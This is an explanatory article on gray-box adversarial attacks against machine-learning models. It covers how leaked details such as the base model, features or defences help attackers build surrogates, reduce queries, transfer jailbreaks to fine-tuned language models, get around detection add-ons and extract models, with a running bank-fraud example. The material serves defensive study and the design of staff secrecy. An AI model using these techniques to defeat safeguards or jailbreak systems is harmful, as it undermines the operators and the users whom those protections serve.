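# Insider leaks and gray-box attacks: how partial knowledge of an AI model exposes it, and what staff secrecy and audits can do

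## What is a gray-box attack, and what do insiders have to do with it?

A gray-box attack is an attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system by someone who knows part, but not all, of how its developers built or protect it. The term belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data. A gray-box attack falls between a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, and a black-box attack, in which the attacker can only send inputs and see what comes back. Some of what a gray-box attacker knows will come from public documents, and some may come from insiders, the people whose work gives them access to the system or to knowledge about it. Insiders may reveal this knowledge on purpose or without noticing.

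Suppose a bank uses an AI model to score card payments for fraud. A fraudster outside the bank can only attempt payments and see which ones are declined. Then one of the bank's engineers mentions in a conference talk which public model her team started from, and the fraudster downloads it. He now has a close relative of the bank's model, which he can probe as often as he likes without sending the bank a suspicious payment. He still lacks the bank's own version, which was trained further on the bank's records, and its weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. He would have to test whether tricks that work on the public model also work on the bank's. He learned which model to download without anyone breaking into the bank's systems, or breaking any rule if the bank had cleared the engineer's slides beforehand.

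### The three levels of access

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture (how the network's layers are arranged and connected) and the hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training). Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a very strong assumption, but studying it tests a system against the worst adversary it could meet. The category also includes adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence in place.

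A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical kind because the attacker needs only the interface that ordinary users have.

The taxonomy describes a range of gray-box attacks. An attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters, or weights. He might have the model and its parameters but not the training data. Or he might have data with the same distribution as the training data and know the feature representation, meaning the quantities that the system computes from a raw input and passes to the model. Vassilev and colleagues single out feature knowledge as important in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare. The bank's model, for example, receives quantities computed from a payment, perhaps the amount relative to the customer's usual spending and the hours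 since the last purchase, so a fraudster who knows which quantities it uses knows which ones to disguise.

These definitions come from the taxonomy's chapter on predictive AI, the kind that classifies or scores. The chapter on generative AI sorts attacks by learning stage, goal and capability, and has no matching section on what the attacker knows. Writers on chatbots and AI agents have adapted the three terms in their own ways.

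### One word for several attackers

NIST's range is wide, and authors have settled at very different points in it, some of them arguably outside it.

*Invisible Hands* (2025), which describes an attack that alters single bits of a language model, gives the attacker only the architecture, on the grounds that developers commonly publish architectures in model cards, the documents that describe a release, but guard weights that may have cost millions of dollars in computation. Such an attacker needs no insider. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), also counts an attacker who has the architecture without the weights as gray-box, but it includes one who lacks the weights and has similar training data as well. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), however, classes an attacker who knows only how the training data are distributed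 as black-box, although he knows much the same as the second attacker in Guo and colleagues' definition.

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines a gray-box attacker as someone who may know almost everything, including the features, architecture, weights and training data, but not the defence. *DAFAR* (2021), which proposes an add-on to detect adversarial examples (inputs altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output), makes a similar assumption. Its attacker knows the unprotected model but is unaware of the add-on. The evaluation concentrates on this attacker because, the paper argues, confidentiality and product packaging make it hard for outsiders to learn everything. That may well be true of many products. But the attacker is unaware of the very defence being tested, so a single remark from an employee about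 the add-on would put him outside the conditions of the experiment.

"Gray-box" has acquired another meaning for language models. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) classes an attack as gray-box when the attacker can read token-level log-probabilities, the scores a model gives to each candidate for the next fragment of text, but has no access to its parameters. Such an attacker sees more of the model's output but may know nothing about how it was built. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) had already noted that researchers have no common view on whether an attacker who sees a probability along with the classification is still working in a black box.

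The definition closest to the bank's case comes from robotics. In *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a gray-box attacker might know which language model plans a robot's tasks and the programming interface that goes with it, but has no access to the motor controllers or the hardware safety filters. The survey links insiders to the white-box level, which it uses to simulate malicious staff or a complete leak. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also links insiders to the white-box level, and its gray-box attacker has such things as architectural designs, training regimes, logs or documentation. Linking insiders to full knowledge makes sense for an employee who uses his own access to attack. It does not describe the engineer at the conference, who passes one fact to a stranger and so turns him from a black-box attacker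 into a gray-box one. The second work also finds that several high-impact attacks on AI agents, including prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the system reads), succeed with black-box access alone.

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) replaces the term "gray-box" with "restricted knowledge white-box", arguing that partial knowledge may lead to more. Under this definition, an attack is a kind of white-box attack if the attacker knows anything beyond the model's predictions. The argument has some force, since an attacker who knows the base model can learn a good deal more by studying it. But "restricted", like "gray-box", doesn't specify which knowledge the attacker has.

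The remedy is rather plain, and it is not new. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) observed that researchers used even "black box" inconsistently, often for differing amounts of gray-box access, and asked them to specify the access they allowed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) declined to redefine the vocabulary once more and listed instead what a defender might reveal or keep secret:

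- the model's architecture and its weights;
- the training algorithm and the training data;
- any randomness the system uses when it answers, either the actual values or only their distribution;
- where the weights are secret, whether the attacker may query the model, and whether he then sees detailed scores or only the top answer.

Ling and colleagues make the same demand of gray-box attacks, and want authors to state what the attacker doesn't know as well as what he does. A gray-box claim means little without such a list. A tester could reproduce the bank's situation from a list stating that the attacker knows the base model and sees whether each payment goes through, but doesn't know the further training data, the features, the weights or the score at which the bank declines a payment.

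### What there is to know, and who knows it

The list of model details that could leak has to be longer than the one researchers use for experiments, because an attacker may go after the computers around a model as well as the model. "Model details" here means any non-public fact about how a system is built or defended. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, covers a narrower class of "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, and excludes weights and raw datasets. It describes only in general terms who holds such knowledge. A small research team can keep some secrets to itself, but many techniques must reach engineers, IT staff and others before anyone can apply them, and some reach executives in slideshows. Firms divide work differently,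 but for the bank this suggests roughly the following.

| Kind of detail | In the bank's case | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The type, number and size of the network's layers | Model developers; often the public, through model cards |
| Base model | The public model that the team started from | Developers, product managers, the vendor, anyone who has seen the project slides |
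| Training data | Past payments, with a mark on the fraudulent ones | The data team, labelling contractors |
| Features | The quantities computed from each payment | Data scientists, fraud analysts |
| Training settings | The hyperparameters and the order of training steps | The few people who run the training |
| Filters and system instructions | Fixed rules around the model; for a chatbot, also the standing text that steers its answers | Security and product staff, testers, outside evaluators |
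| Names and locations of internal systems | The server that stores the weights, the account that can read them | IT staff, the cloud provider's support staff |

The details in the table vary greatly in how easily they leak. The name of a base model fits into half a sentence, while a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many to reveal in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat size as one of four properties that determine how hard a piece of know-how is to protect, along with the number of people who need it, the medium it exists in, and whether outsiders can infer it from the system's behaviour. They see no strong correlation between the strategic value of an insight and the ease of defending it, and some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to overhear. The same training recipe may also exist as code, as an internal document and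 in the memories of the people who wrote it, so securing the code does not stop those people from revealing it.

The last of the four properties limits how much anyone can blame on staff. Outsiders may partly infer a new model's architecture from published benchmark results, or from its outputs and the time it takes to produce them, so an attacker who knows something non-public has not necessarily had help from staff.

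### Insiders and their leaks

*Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines an insider as anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" such things as an organisation's staff, premises, information and computer systems. For AI systems, this includes former staff, who still know what they learned about a model after losing access to it, and people who know how the system works but never use it. The agency's examples include contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff. At an AI developer, outside evaluators who work inside the company would also count. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that AI agents working within an organisation could pose insider threats too.

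A leak occurs when details of a model reach someone who is not authorised to have them. Leaks by insiders can be divided into four cases, according to what the insider intended.

Some insiders leak maliciously. CISA says they act for personal gain or out of a personal grievance, which often follows a missed promotion or a dismissal. It treats collusion as a subset of these cases, in which outside criminals recruit an insider for fraud, espionage or intellectual property theft.

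Others are careless. CISA distinguishes negligence, where a person knows the policy and ignores it, from accident, such as mistyping an address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. The bank's engineer could fall under either category or neither, depending on whether the bank had a rule about talks, whether she knew it, and whether someone approved what she said.

Someone can also elicit a leak by drawing details out of an insider who does not realise what he is giving away. CISA has no separate heading for this, though its examples of accidents include opening an infected attachment in a phishing email. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give it far more weight. The 20 specialists they consulted rated human intelligence gathering, and exploiting weaknesses in personnel and procedure, as highly feasible for adversaries at every level of capability. These ratings are expert judgements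 about what could work, not counts of actual cases. AI may be making the approach easier. CISA's revised handbook for insider-threat programmes now covers AI used to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

Finally, an insider may disclose details to raise a concern, believing that a system is dangerous or that the employer is hiding something. CISA's scheme has no category for this motive, because it defines intentional threats as harm done for personal benefit or out of personal grievance. It also lists unauthorised disclosure among the damaging behaviours, next to espionage and sabotage. An organisation that adopted the scheme unchanged would therefore have to classify a warning about an unsafe model with theft. The motive makes no difference to an attacker, though, who can exploit a filter's weak spot whatever the insider's reason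 for disclosing it.

### Attacking a system and copying it

A leaked detail about an AI system can help someone attack it or build another like it. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) draw this distinction for model extraction, in which an outsider infers a model's parameters, structure or behaviour from its answers to queries. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, they distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants the model for economic reasons, because it was expensive to make. In reconnaissance, the attacker wants a copy he can study with white-box access to prepare an attack on the original.

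The thief and the attacker want different copies of the model. Suppose O(x) is the original model's answer to an input x, Ô(x) is the copy's answer, and y is the correct answer. The thief cares about accuracy, the probability that Ô(x) = y, and would be glad if the copy avoided the original's mistakes. The attacker cares about fidelity, the probability that Ô(x) = O(x), mistakes included. Jagielski and colleagues point out that when a copy has higher fidelity, more of the adversarial examples prepared on it also fool the original. For example, a rival bank would want a copied fraud detector to catch fraud, while a fraudster would want it to miss the same payments as the original.

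The distinction also affects which leaked details matter. A training recipe is very valuable to a competitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose main worry is replication, note that a stolen technique can be used across several generations of models, and they cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But they add that the recipe is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. The fraudster has none of these and hardly needs them. The name of the base model, or the score at which the bank declines a payment, may be more useful to him than the whole recipe, though a competitor would probably care little about either.

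Most publicly reported leaks from AI companies involve copying, whether for competition or espionage. When an engineer takes training code to a rival firm, the case shows that model details get out, but it would take separate evidence to show that anyone has used such details to deceive a model or get past its filters.

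## How does partial knowledge of a model help an attacker?

A leaked detail helps an attacker if it means he doesn't have to discover something by testing the real system. It may let him build a better stand-in for the system, send fewer test inputs, start from weaknesses others have already found, design his attack around the existing defence, or complete a copy of the model that he could otherwise make only in part. These uses overlap a good deal, mostly because an attacker with a good stand-in can do nearly all of his work on it without being observed.

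### Building a closer surrogate

Researchers call the stand-in a surrogate model. The attacker prepares adversarial examples on the surrogate, which he can inspect freely, and sends them to the target, hoping they transfer, meaning that they fool the target too. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) divides what he might know into four items: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm (with the objective it minimises) and the learned weights. He has to approximate whatever he lacks, by collecting similar data, picking a plausible algorithm or training the surrogate to get a set of weights. If one of these items leaks, he can use the real one instead. Guo and colleagues observe that their gray-box attackers can train better surrogates than a black-box attacker could.

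An outsider may still infer some of these facts without a leak. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work in which researchers trained a second model to predict a target's architecture, training procedure and training data from its answers to a series of queries. An attacker can then look for a surrogate with the same attributes.

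A surrogate that differs from the target in some respects can apparently produce better adversarial examples than a closer copy. Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for each target and 5,900 different images for each surrogate, without querying the target. On average, attacks transferred better from simple surrogates than from complex ones. The simple surrogates were strongly regularised, meaning they were trained with a penalty that stops a model from fitting its data too closely. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the images did about as well. An attacker who learns that the target is weakly regularised therefore gains little by copying that setting.

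The advice is different for poisoning, where the attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. The best surrogates for poisoning generally had about the same regularisation as the target, and Demontis and colleagues recommend that the attacker find out the target's regularisation level. In the bank's case, the leaked training setting would be more useful to someone who can tamper with the payment records than to someone who can only submit payments.

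### The mathematics of transfer

A model's loss measures how wrong its output is for a given input. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each input value increases, and together these rates point in the direction of steepest rise. An attacker who wants a wrong answer moves the input in that direction. A white-box attacker can compute the target's gradient, g, but an attacker with a surrogate must follow the surrogate's gradient, ĝ, instead.

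If he moves the input a distance e along ĝ, the target's loss rises, to a first approximation, by

ΔL ≈ e × ‖g‖ × cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between g and ĝ. This follows from the ordinary rule for small changes: multiply the change in each input value by the target's rate for that value, and add up the results. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is negative when the surrogate leads the attacker in the wrong direction. A white-box attacker would get the full e × ‖g‖, so the cosine is the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

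Suppose the target's gradient has length 4 and the attacker can move the input a distance of 0.5. With full knowledge, he would raise the loss by 2. With a poor surrogate, whose gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's, he raises it by 0.2. If someone then tells him the name of the base model and he builds a better surrogate with a cosine of 0.5, a change of the same size raises the loss by 1. If he needs a rise of 1 to get a wrong answer, he would have had to move the input a distance of 2.5 with the poor surrogate, and a person or a simple check might notice a change that large.

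Knowledge that improves the surrogate affects only the cosine. The length of the gradient depends on the target, and its developers can shorten it by regularising more strongly, though too much regularisation makes the model worse at its job. The distance depends on how much the attacker can change without being caught or defeating the purpose of the attack. An attack built on a poor surrogate may therefore succeed if the target's gradients are large, and one built on a good surrogate may fail if they are small. In Demontis and colleagues' experiments on digits and Android malware, transferred attacks came closer to the white-box result when the cosine was higher.

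The approximation is good when the move is small, or when the loss is close to a straight line over the distance moved, as it tends to be in strongly regularised models. On a curved loss, the gradient changes along the way. Attackers therefore take many small steps and compute a new gradient at each, but the surrogate's gradients may match the target's less closely as the input moves. Cheng and colleagues found that, on an image classifier, the surrogate's gradient was useful at the start of an attack but became less so as the attack went on. The formula also assumes ordinary straight-line distance, and it changes somewhat when the size of the move is limited in other ways. A higher loss doesn't always produce a wrong decision, since the input may still be on the correct side of the model's decision boundary.

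Some results don't fit the formula. A decision tree has no useful gradient, because its output jumps from one answer to another instead of changing gradually. Yet attacks that Demontis and colleagues prepared on other models fooled random forests, which are collections of such trees, on the digit images. One tree classified an image as an 8 whenever a particular pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. In some of the poisoning experiments, an attack prepared on a surrogate did more damage than one prepared on the target itself. Under the formula this is impossible, since a cosine can't be greater than 1. A smoother surrogate probably keeps the search from getting stuck where it would have on the target.

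Text adds a further difficulty, because an attacker can't move a word slightly towards another word the way he can slightly brighten a pixel. The formula is therefore at best an analogy for language models, and evidence about them has to come from other sources.

### Needing fewer queries

An attacker without a surrogate can estimate the target model's gradient by querying the model, if it returns scores as well as answers. The most direct method uses two-sided differences. The attacker raises one input value by a small amount δ and records the loss, then lowers the original value by δ and records the loss again. Subtracting the second loss from the first and dividing by 2δ gives an estimate of one entry of the gradient. He has to repeat this for every input value, so an input with d values takes 2d queries, as *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) observes.

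A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so estimating one gradient takes 6,144 queries, two per value. An attack of ten steps would take 61,440. Larger images need many more. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) gives 536,406 queries for one gradient on an image of 299 by 299 pixels. *Prior Convictions* (2018) gives 268,204 for the same size with the one-sided method, which needs about half as many queries because it changes each value in only one direction. With a surrogate, the attacker computes each gradient on his own machine and needs no queries until he has something to test.

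This comparison overstates the surrogate's advantage, because attackers who have to rely on queries have much better methods. They can shift all the input values at once in a random direction and use the change in the loss to make a rough estimate of the gradient. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) compares several such methods, and the one that needs the fewest queries uses 2 per step, however large the input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent query-based attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries in total.

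A surrogate still helps an attacker who uses these methods. Cheng and colleagues drew random directions that leaned towards the gradient of a surrogate, and compared this with drawing them evenly. They attacked three image classifiers, allowing up to 10,000 queries for each image. The success rates hardly differed, but the average number of queries in a successful attack fell considerably:

| Target | Even random directions | Directions leaning towards the surrogate | Saving |
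|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 43% |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 56% |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 61% |

The saving was largest for ResNet-50, which is from the same family as the surrogate, the deeper ResNet-152. One would expect this if a related surrogate is more useful, but three targets are too few to establish it.

The same work gives a rule for when a surrogate is worth using. Let D be the number of input values and q the number of queries the attacker would use per gradient. The surrogate's direction does not help if the squared cosine is at most 1/(D + 2q − 2). If it is at least (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2), the attacker does best, within this method, to follow the surrogate and skip the q queries, though he still needs a few to estimate the cosine. For the small image with 3,072 values and 50 queries per gradient, the limits are cosines of about 0.018 and 0.18. So the poor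 surrogate in the earlier example, with a cosine of 0.1, is worth combining with queries, and the better one, with a cosine of 0.5, can replace them. The limits are this low because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost always nearly at right angles to the gradient, so even a mediocre surrogate is much better than a random guess.

An attacker who sees only the final answer, like the fraudster whose payment either goes through or doesn't, has less information, but a surrogate can narrow his search too. *QEBA* (2020) is an attack that searches along the boundary where the model's answer changes. It takes gradients from reference models, finds the main directions in which those gradients vary, and searches only among those directions.

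An attacker who makes fewer queries gives the defender fewer chances to notice. In the bank's case every query is a payment, and thousands of strange payments from a handful of cards would probably attract attention long before the fraudster had finished. A single payment that he had prepared on a surrogate might go unnoticed.

### Starting from the weaknesses of a public base model

An attacker who knows the name of the base model can skip most of the work of building a surrogate, because he can download the model whose weights the target started from. If further training left the base model's weaknesses in place, he can look for them in the downloaded copy.

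In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied how partial knowledge of a model helps an attacker prepare jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Their attacker knows which public model the target was built from and has a full copy of it, but knows nothing about the further training and can't query the target while preparing. They found that jailbreaks prepared on that public model transferred to the target better than those prepared on unrelated models.

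Tan and colleagues then looked for the reason inside the base model. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that represents the text. They trained several versions of a base model on different tasks, recorded which jailbreaks still worked on each version, and fitted a simple linear classifier to predict this from the base model's representations alone. They then tested the classifier on a version not used to fit it. For models derived from Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, the classifier was right about 75 per cent of the time or more when it used representations from roughly the fifteenth layer onwards. This held even when the version left out was trained on mathematics and the others were not.

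So the attacker can estimate which of his prompts will still work after further training before he sends any. He can train the other versions himself, on data unrelated to the target's. Tan and colleagues hypothesise that a model's training to refuse harmful requests is concentrated in certain parts of its representations, and that ordinary further training mostly leaves these parts alone. The prediction result supports this, but the 75 per cent figure still leaves many jailbreaks that behave otherwise, and it would be weaker evidence if most of the prompts had the same outcome anyway. The experiments also used open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and public training sets, not commercial products with filters.

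If the hypothesis is right, one weakness in a popular base model exposes every product built on it, including unreleased ones. An attacker who knows the base model's name may not need to find the weakness himself, because other people study public models and publish the flaws they find.

### Aiming at the defence

Many systems surround the model with checks. An attacker who doesn't know about a check may set off its alarm with an input that fools the model. If he knows how the check works, he can search for an input that also avoids the alarm. Let L(x′) be the model's loss on the altered input x′, A(x′) the alarm score that the check assigns to it, and t the score at which the alarm goes off. He looks for an x′ that makes L(x′) as high as possible while keeping A(x′) below t.

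A fraudster doesn't need any mathematics to get around a simple rule. If a bank holds every payment above a fixed amount for review, and an employee mentions the amount, the fraudster can keep his payments just under it.

Some more elaborate defences contain a step with no usable gradient, which stops attacks that follow gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a way round this, which Vassilev and colleagues describe in their taxonomy. The attacker runs the real step when computing the model's output, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when working backwards to find the gradient. To do this, the attacker has to know that the step is there and roughly what it does.

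Vassilev and colleagues report two larger exercises of this kind. In one, researchers bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples. In a later one, they defeated all 13 defences they studied, using attacks designed for each. These results show what people can do when they know a defence well, but they are much weaker evidence about an attacker who knows only its name. Still, even coarse knowledge can be enough to change an attacker's method. When Cheng and colleagues attacked defended classifiers, they first smoothed the surrogate's gradient, because smoothed gradients generally work better against such models.

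### Completing a partial extraction

*Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) reviews methods of model extraction. In several of them, a leaked detail would give the attacker information they lack.

For simple models, extraction can be a matter of solving equations. Suppose the bank used a logistic regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p of fraud. Then for every payment

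log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where the x's are the features and the w's are the weights. With 20 features there are 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen queries are enough to find them all, provided that the attacker sees exact probabilities. But he can write down these equations only if he knows that the model is a logistic regression and which features it uses. Those two facts turn a pile of answers into a solvable problem.

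Large neural networks generally allow no such shortcut, so attackers usually train an imitation. They send inputs to the target and train their own model to reproduce its answers. Khaled and colleagues describe an attack of this kind on language models such as Google's BERT, in which the attacker starts from the same public model as the victim did. The queries can be nonsensical, random sequences of words. An attacker who starts from the right base model already has whatever the victim's further training left unchanged, and only has to learn what it changed.

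An attacker who shares a computer with the target model, or owns a device that runs it, may instead be able to infer the network's architecture from its timing, memory use or power consumption.

Knowing how a model is defended can also help an attacker. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct answers, to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. Khaled and colleagues extracted image classifiers trained with and without it, and found the adversarially trained ones easier to copy. Compared with copies of the other classifiers, their copies achieved up to 1.2 times the accuracy and agreement with the original, using less than 0.75 times the queries. They also inherited some of the resistance to adversarial examples, which would benefit a thief. A developer who announces that a model is adversarially trained may therefore reveal to attackers who want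 to copy it, rather than fool it, that they will need fewer queries.

An attacker who extracts a model for reconnaissance ends up with a surrogate, and has paid for it with queries at the outset.

### How separate details combine

Two facts that each look harmless can together identify the base model. Suppose the bank's team could reasonably have started from any of 40 public models. The bank gives the size of the team's model in a job advertisement, and 5 of the 40 are that size. At a trade fair, one of the bank's analysts says that the project began the week a certain model came out, without naming it, and 8 of the 40 came out around that time. If size and release date are unrelated, about 40 × 5/40 × 8/40 = 1 model should fit both descriptions, so anyone who reads the advertisement and hears the remark can work out which model the team used.

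Details can also combine because an attacker can use some of them to work out another. Of the four items that Demontis and colleagues list, the weights are the result of running the learning algorithm on the training data with the chosen features, so an attacker who has the other three can run the training himself. For a regularised logistic regression, he would get practically the same weights as the bank, because that kind of training has a single best solution. Training a neural network involves random choices, so he would get a similar model, possibly quite a close one, but not a duplicate. If the other three items leak, the bank could therefore lose much of what it was protecting even if the file of weights stays secret.

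Some details are of little use to an attacker until he has others. A fraudster who can't compute scores can't use the score at which the bank declines a payment. Once he has a good surrogate model to estimate scores, he can use that threshold to judge how much he needs to change a payment and which of his prepared payments is most likely to be approved. It is therefore hard for staff to judge the harm in a single disclosure, because it depends on what the listener already has, which they usually don't know.

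### When a detail is useless

A detail may be out of date. If the bank has moved to another base model, the name of the old one will lead the fraudster to build the wrong surrogate. If the bank has only retrained the same model on newer payments, his attack may weaken much less. The effect also depends on how he prepared the attack. Demontis and colleagues illustrate how an attack fitted to the quirks of a complex surrogate can fail even against the same type of model trained on different data, while one prepared on a simple surrogate is more likely to still work.

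The attacker may also be unable to act on what he knows. A fraudster might learn that the model compares each payment with the customer's usual spending, but he can only change the payment's amount and delay it by a few hours, not rewrite a stranger's spending history. In the formula, only the part of the target's gradient that lies along the values he can change is useful to him. Malicious software must still work after the attacker disguises it, so in their Android experiments, Demontis and colleagues let the attacker add features to a malicious app but not remove any. Vassilev and colleagues note that methods developed for images often produce impossible inputs in such settings, for example network traffic that no real program could send.

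Similarly, the fraudster may know exactly which equations to solve for the bank's logistic regression, but he can't solve them without the probabilities that go on the left-hand side. If the bank never reveals those, he would have to use methods that need only the yes or no he gets for each payment, and these generally take more queries.

Finally, an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that trick people into giving up passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these without using a model's gradients. They had cropped, masked or blurred the images, which requires knowing only that the detector analyzes images.

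## How much is each kind of information worth to an attacker?

To find out what a detail is worth, researchers can run the same attack with and without it and compare the results. They build the target themselves, or use a public model, and withhold part of what they know from a simulated attacker. These experiments don't measure real leaks, in which the detail may be wrong or out of date and the recipient may not know how to use it.

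The value of a detail also depends on what else the attacker knows, since some details are of little use without others. Some studies measure this value by taking the detail away from an attacker who otherwise knows everything, and others by giving it to an attacker who knows little. The two methods can give different results for the same detail.

### Hiding one thing at a time

*Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to vary each kind of knowledge separately. FAIL stands for features, algorithms, instances and leverage. The first three are kinds of knowledge. An attacker may know some of the features the model uses, the algorithm used to train it, and the instances, or examples, it was trained on. Leverage refers to which features the attacker can change.

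The researchers attacked a neural network that reads handwritten digits, using adversarial examples meant to make it mistake one digit for another specific digit. They also devised a poisoning attack that uses a few harmless-looking examples to make a model misclassify one chosen item, and tried it on a network that recognises objects in photographs and on Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the target, with two figures where they ran two versions of an experiment.

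| What the attacker lacked | Digits, adversarial examples | Photographs, poisoning | Android malware, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Some of the features | 3%, 7% | 63%, 71% | 3%, 12% |
| The exact architecture, algorithm or settings | 10%, 20% | 65%, 67% | 33%, 35% |
| Part of the training data | 18% | 68% | 27% |
| Some or all of the training data, with similar data in its place | 18%, 19% | 62%, 69% | 21%, 29% |

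On the digits, the white-box attacker succeeded 80 per cent of the time, far more often than any of the others. Each of the weaker attackers had to train his own network, so he lacked the target's weights as well as whatever the experiment withheld. Attackers with the right architecture and at least 70 per cent of the training data still succeeded only 18 or 19 per cent of the time, which suggests that most of the gap comes from not having the weights. Compared with those attackers, one whose surrogate had half as many neurons in some of its layers did no worse, and one whose surrogate had a layer too few succeeded perhaps 9 percentage points less often. Each experiment consisted of 100 attacks, so differences of a few points could be chance.

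Suciu and colleagues hid features from an attacker by cropping a border 3 or 6 pixels wide from the digit images he worked with. He probably succeeded 7 per cent of the time with 62 per cent of the pixels and 3 per cent of the time with about a third of them. The paper says that the crops removed 32 and 62 per cent of the pixels, but the images measure 28 by 28 pixels, so the crops leave 22 × 22 = 484 and 16 × 16 = 256 of the 784 pixels, or 62 and 33 per cent. The published percentages are therefore probably the shares that the attacker kept.

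Being unable to change the edge of the image apparently hurt the attacker much less than being unable to see it, although the attacker with cropped images also lacked the weights. An attacker with full knowledge who could alter only 62 per cent of the image did as well as one who could alter all of it. His success fell to 34 per cent when he could alter 41 per cent of the image, and to 4 per cent when he could alter 18 per cent.

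The malware detector allows a cleaner comparison because it is a linear model, so an attacker who has everything else can practically reproduce its weights. Suciu and colleagues ran 1,717 attacks on it at each level of knowledge. Attackers with full knowledge succeeded 50 per cent of the time. Those who knew 60 per cent of the detector's 545,333 features succeeded 12 per cent of the time, and those who knew 20 per cent almost never succeeded. Using a different training method or the wrong settings reduced the success rate far less. Having only a tenth of the training data reduced it by nearly half. Suciu and colleagues concluded that, for a linear classifier, keeping features secret was the most promising defence they had compared.

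Hardly any of this mattered on the photographs. To poison that network, an attacker needs only a fair idea of which images it treats as alike, and a surrogate of the wrong depth or width was good enough for that. One attacker with cropped photographs scored a point higher than the white-box attacker, presumably by chance.

Partial knowledge can also mislead an attacker about how well his attacks will work. The attacker who knew 20 per cent of the malware features succeeded in 79 per cent of attacks on his own surrogate, but in only 3 per cent on the real target. For the attacker whose digit network had one layer too few, the success rate fell from 99 per cent to 10 per cent. An attacker would soon notice the gap if he could try a few inputs on the real system, but not if he had only one attempt.

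### Knowing the model family

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) compared an attacker who doesn't know which image classifier he faces with one who knows only its family, meaning a group of networks that share a basic design but differ in size. The study used 19 public classifiers from five families and measured how often the target gave a wrong answer on 100 photographs after the attacker had altered them. An attacker who knew the family prepared his alterations on its other members. An attacker who didn't know it used one network from each family, so that at least one would be similar to the target.

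The classifiers got about 31 per cent of the unaltered photographs wrong. An attacker who didn't know the target's family raised the average error rate by about 51 points, to 82.2 per cent. Knowing the family added another 4 points, bringing the rate to 86.2 per cent. An attacker who inferred the family from the target's answers reached 85.7 per cent, and a white-box attacker reached 100 per cent.

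That average combines very different cases:

| Target's family | Errors without an attack | Attack prepared on all five families | Attack prepared on the target's family |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 38% | 70% | 64% |
| VGG | 32% | 93% | 96% |
| VGG with batch normalisation | 28% | 93% | 95% |
| ResNet | 30% | 75% | 87% |
| DenseNet | 29% | 80% | 90% |

Knowing the family was worth 12 points against a ResNet and 10 against a DenseNet. There was little left to gain against the two VGG families. Relying on this knowledge hurt the attacker's results against a SqueezeNet, probably because only two of the 19 networks were SqueezeNets, which left him a single surrogate. He could have used that surrogate alongside networks from other families.

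An attacker who is wrong about a model's family can do much worse than one who doesn't know it. Alterations prepared on SqueezeNets raised the error rate of DenseNets only from 29 to 35 per cent, while an attacker who hedged across all five families raised it to 80 per cent. An attacker who believes a false rumour about a model's design may therefore be worse off than if he had heard nothing.

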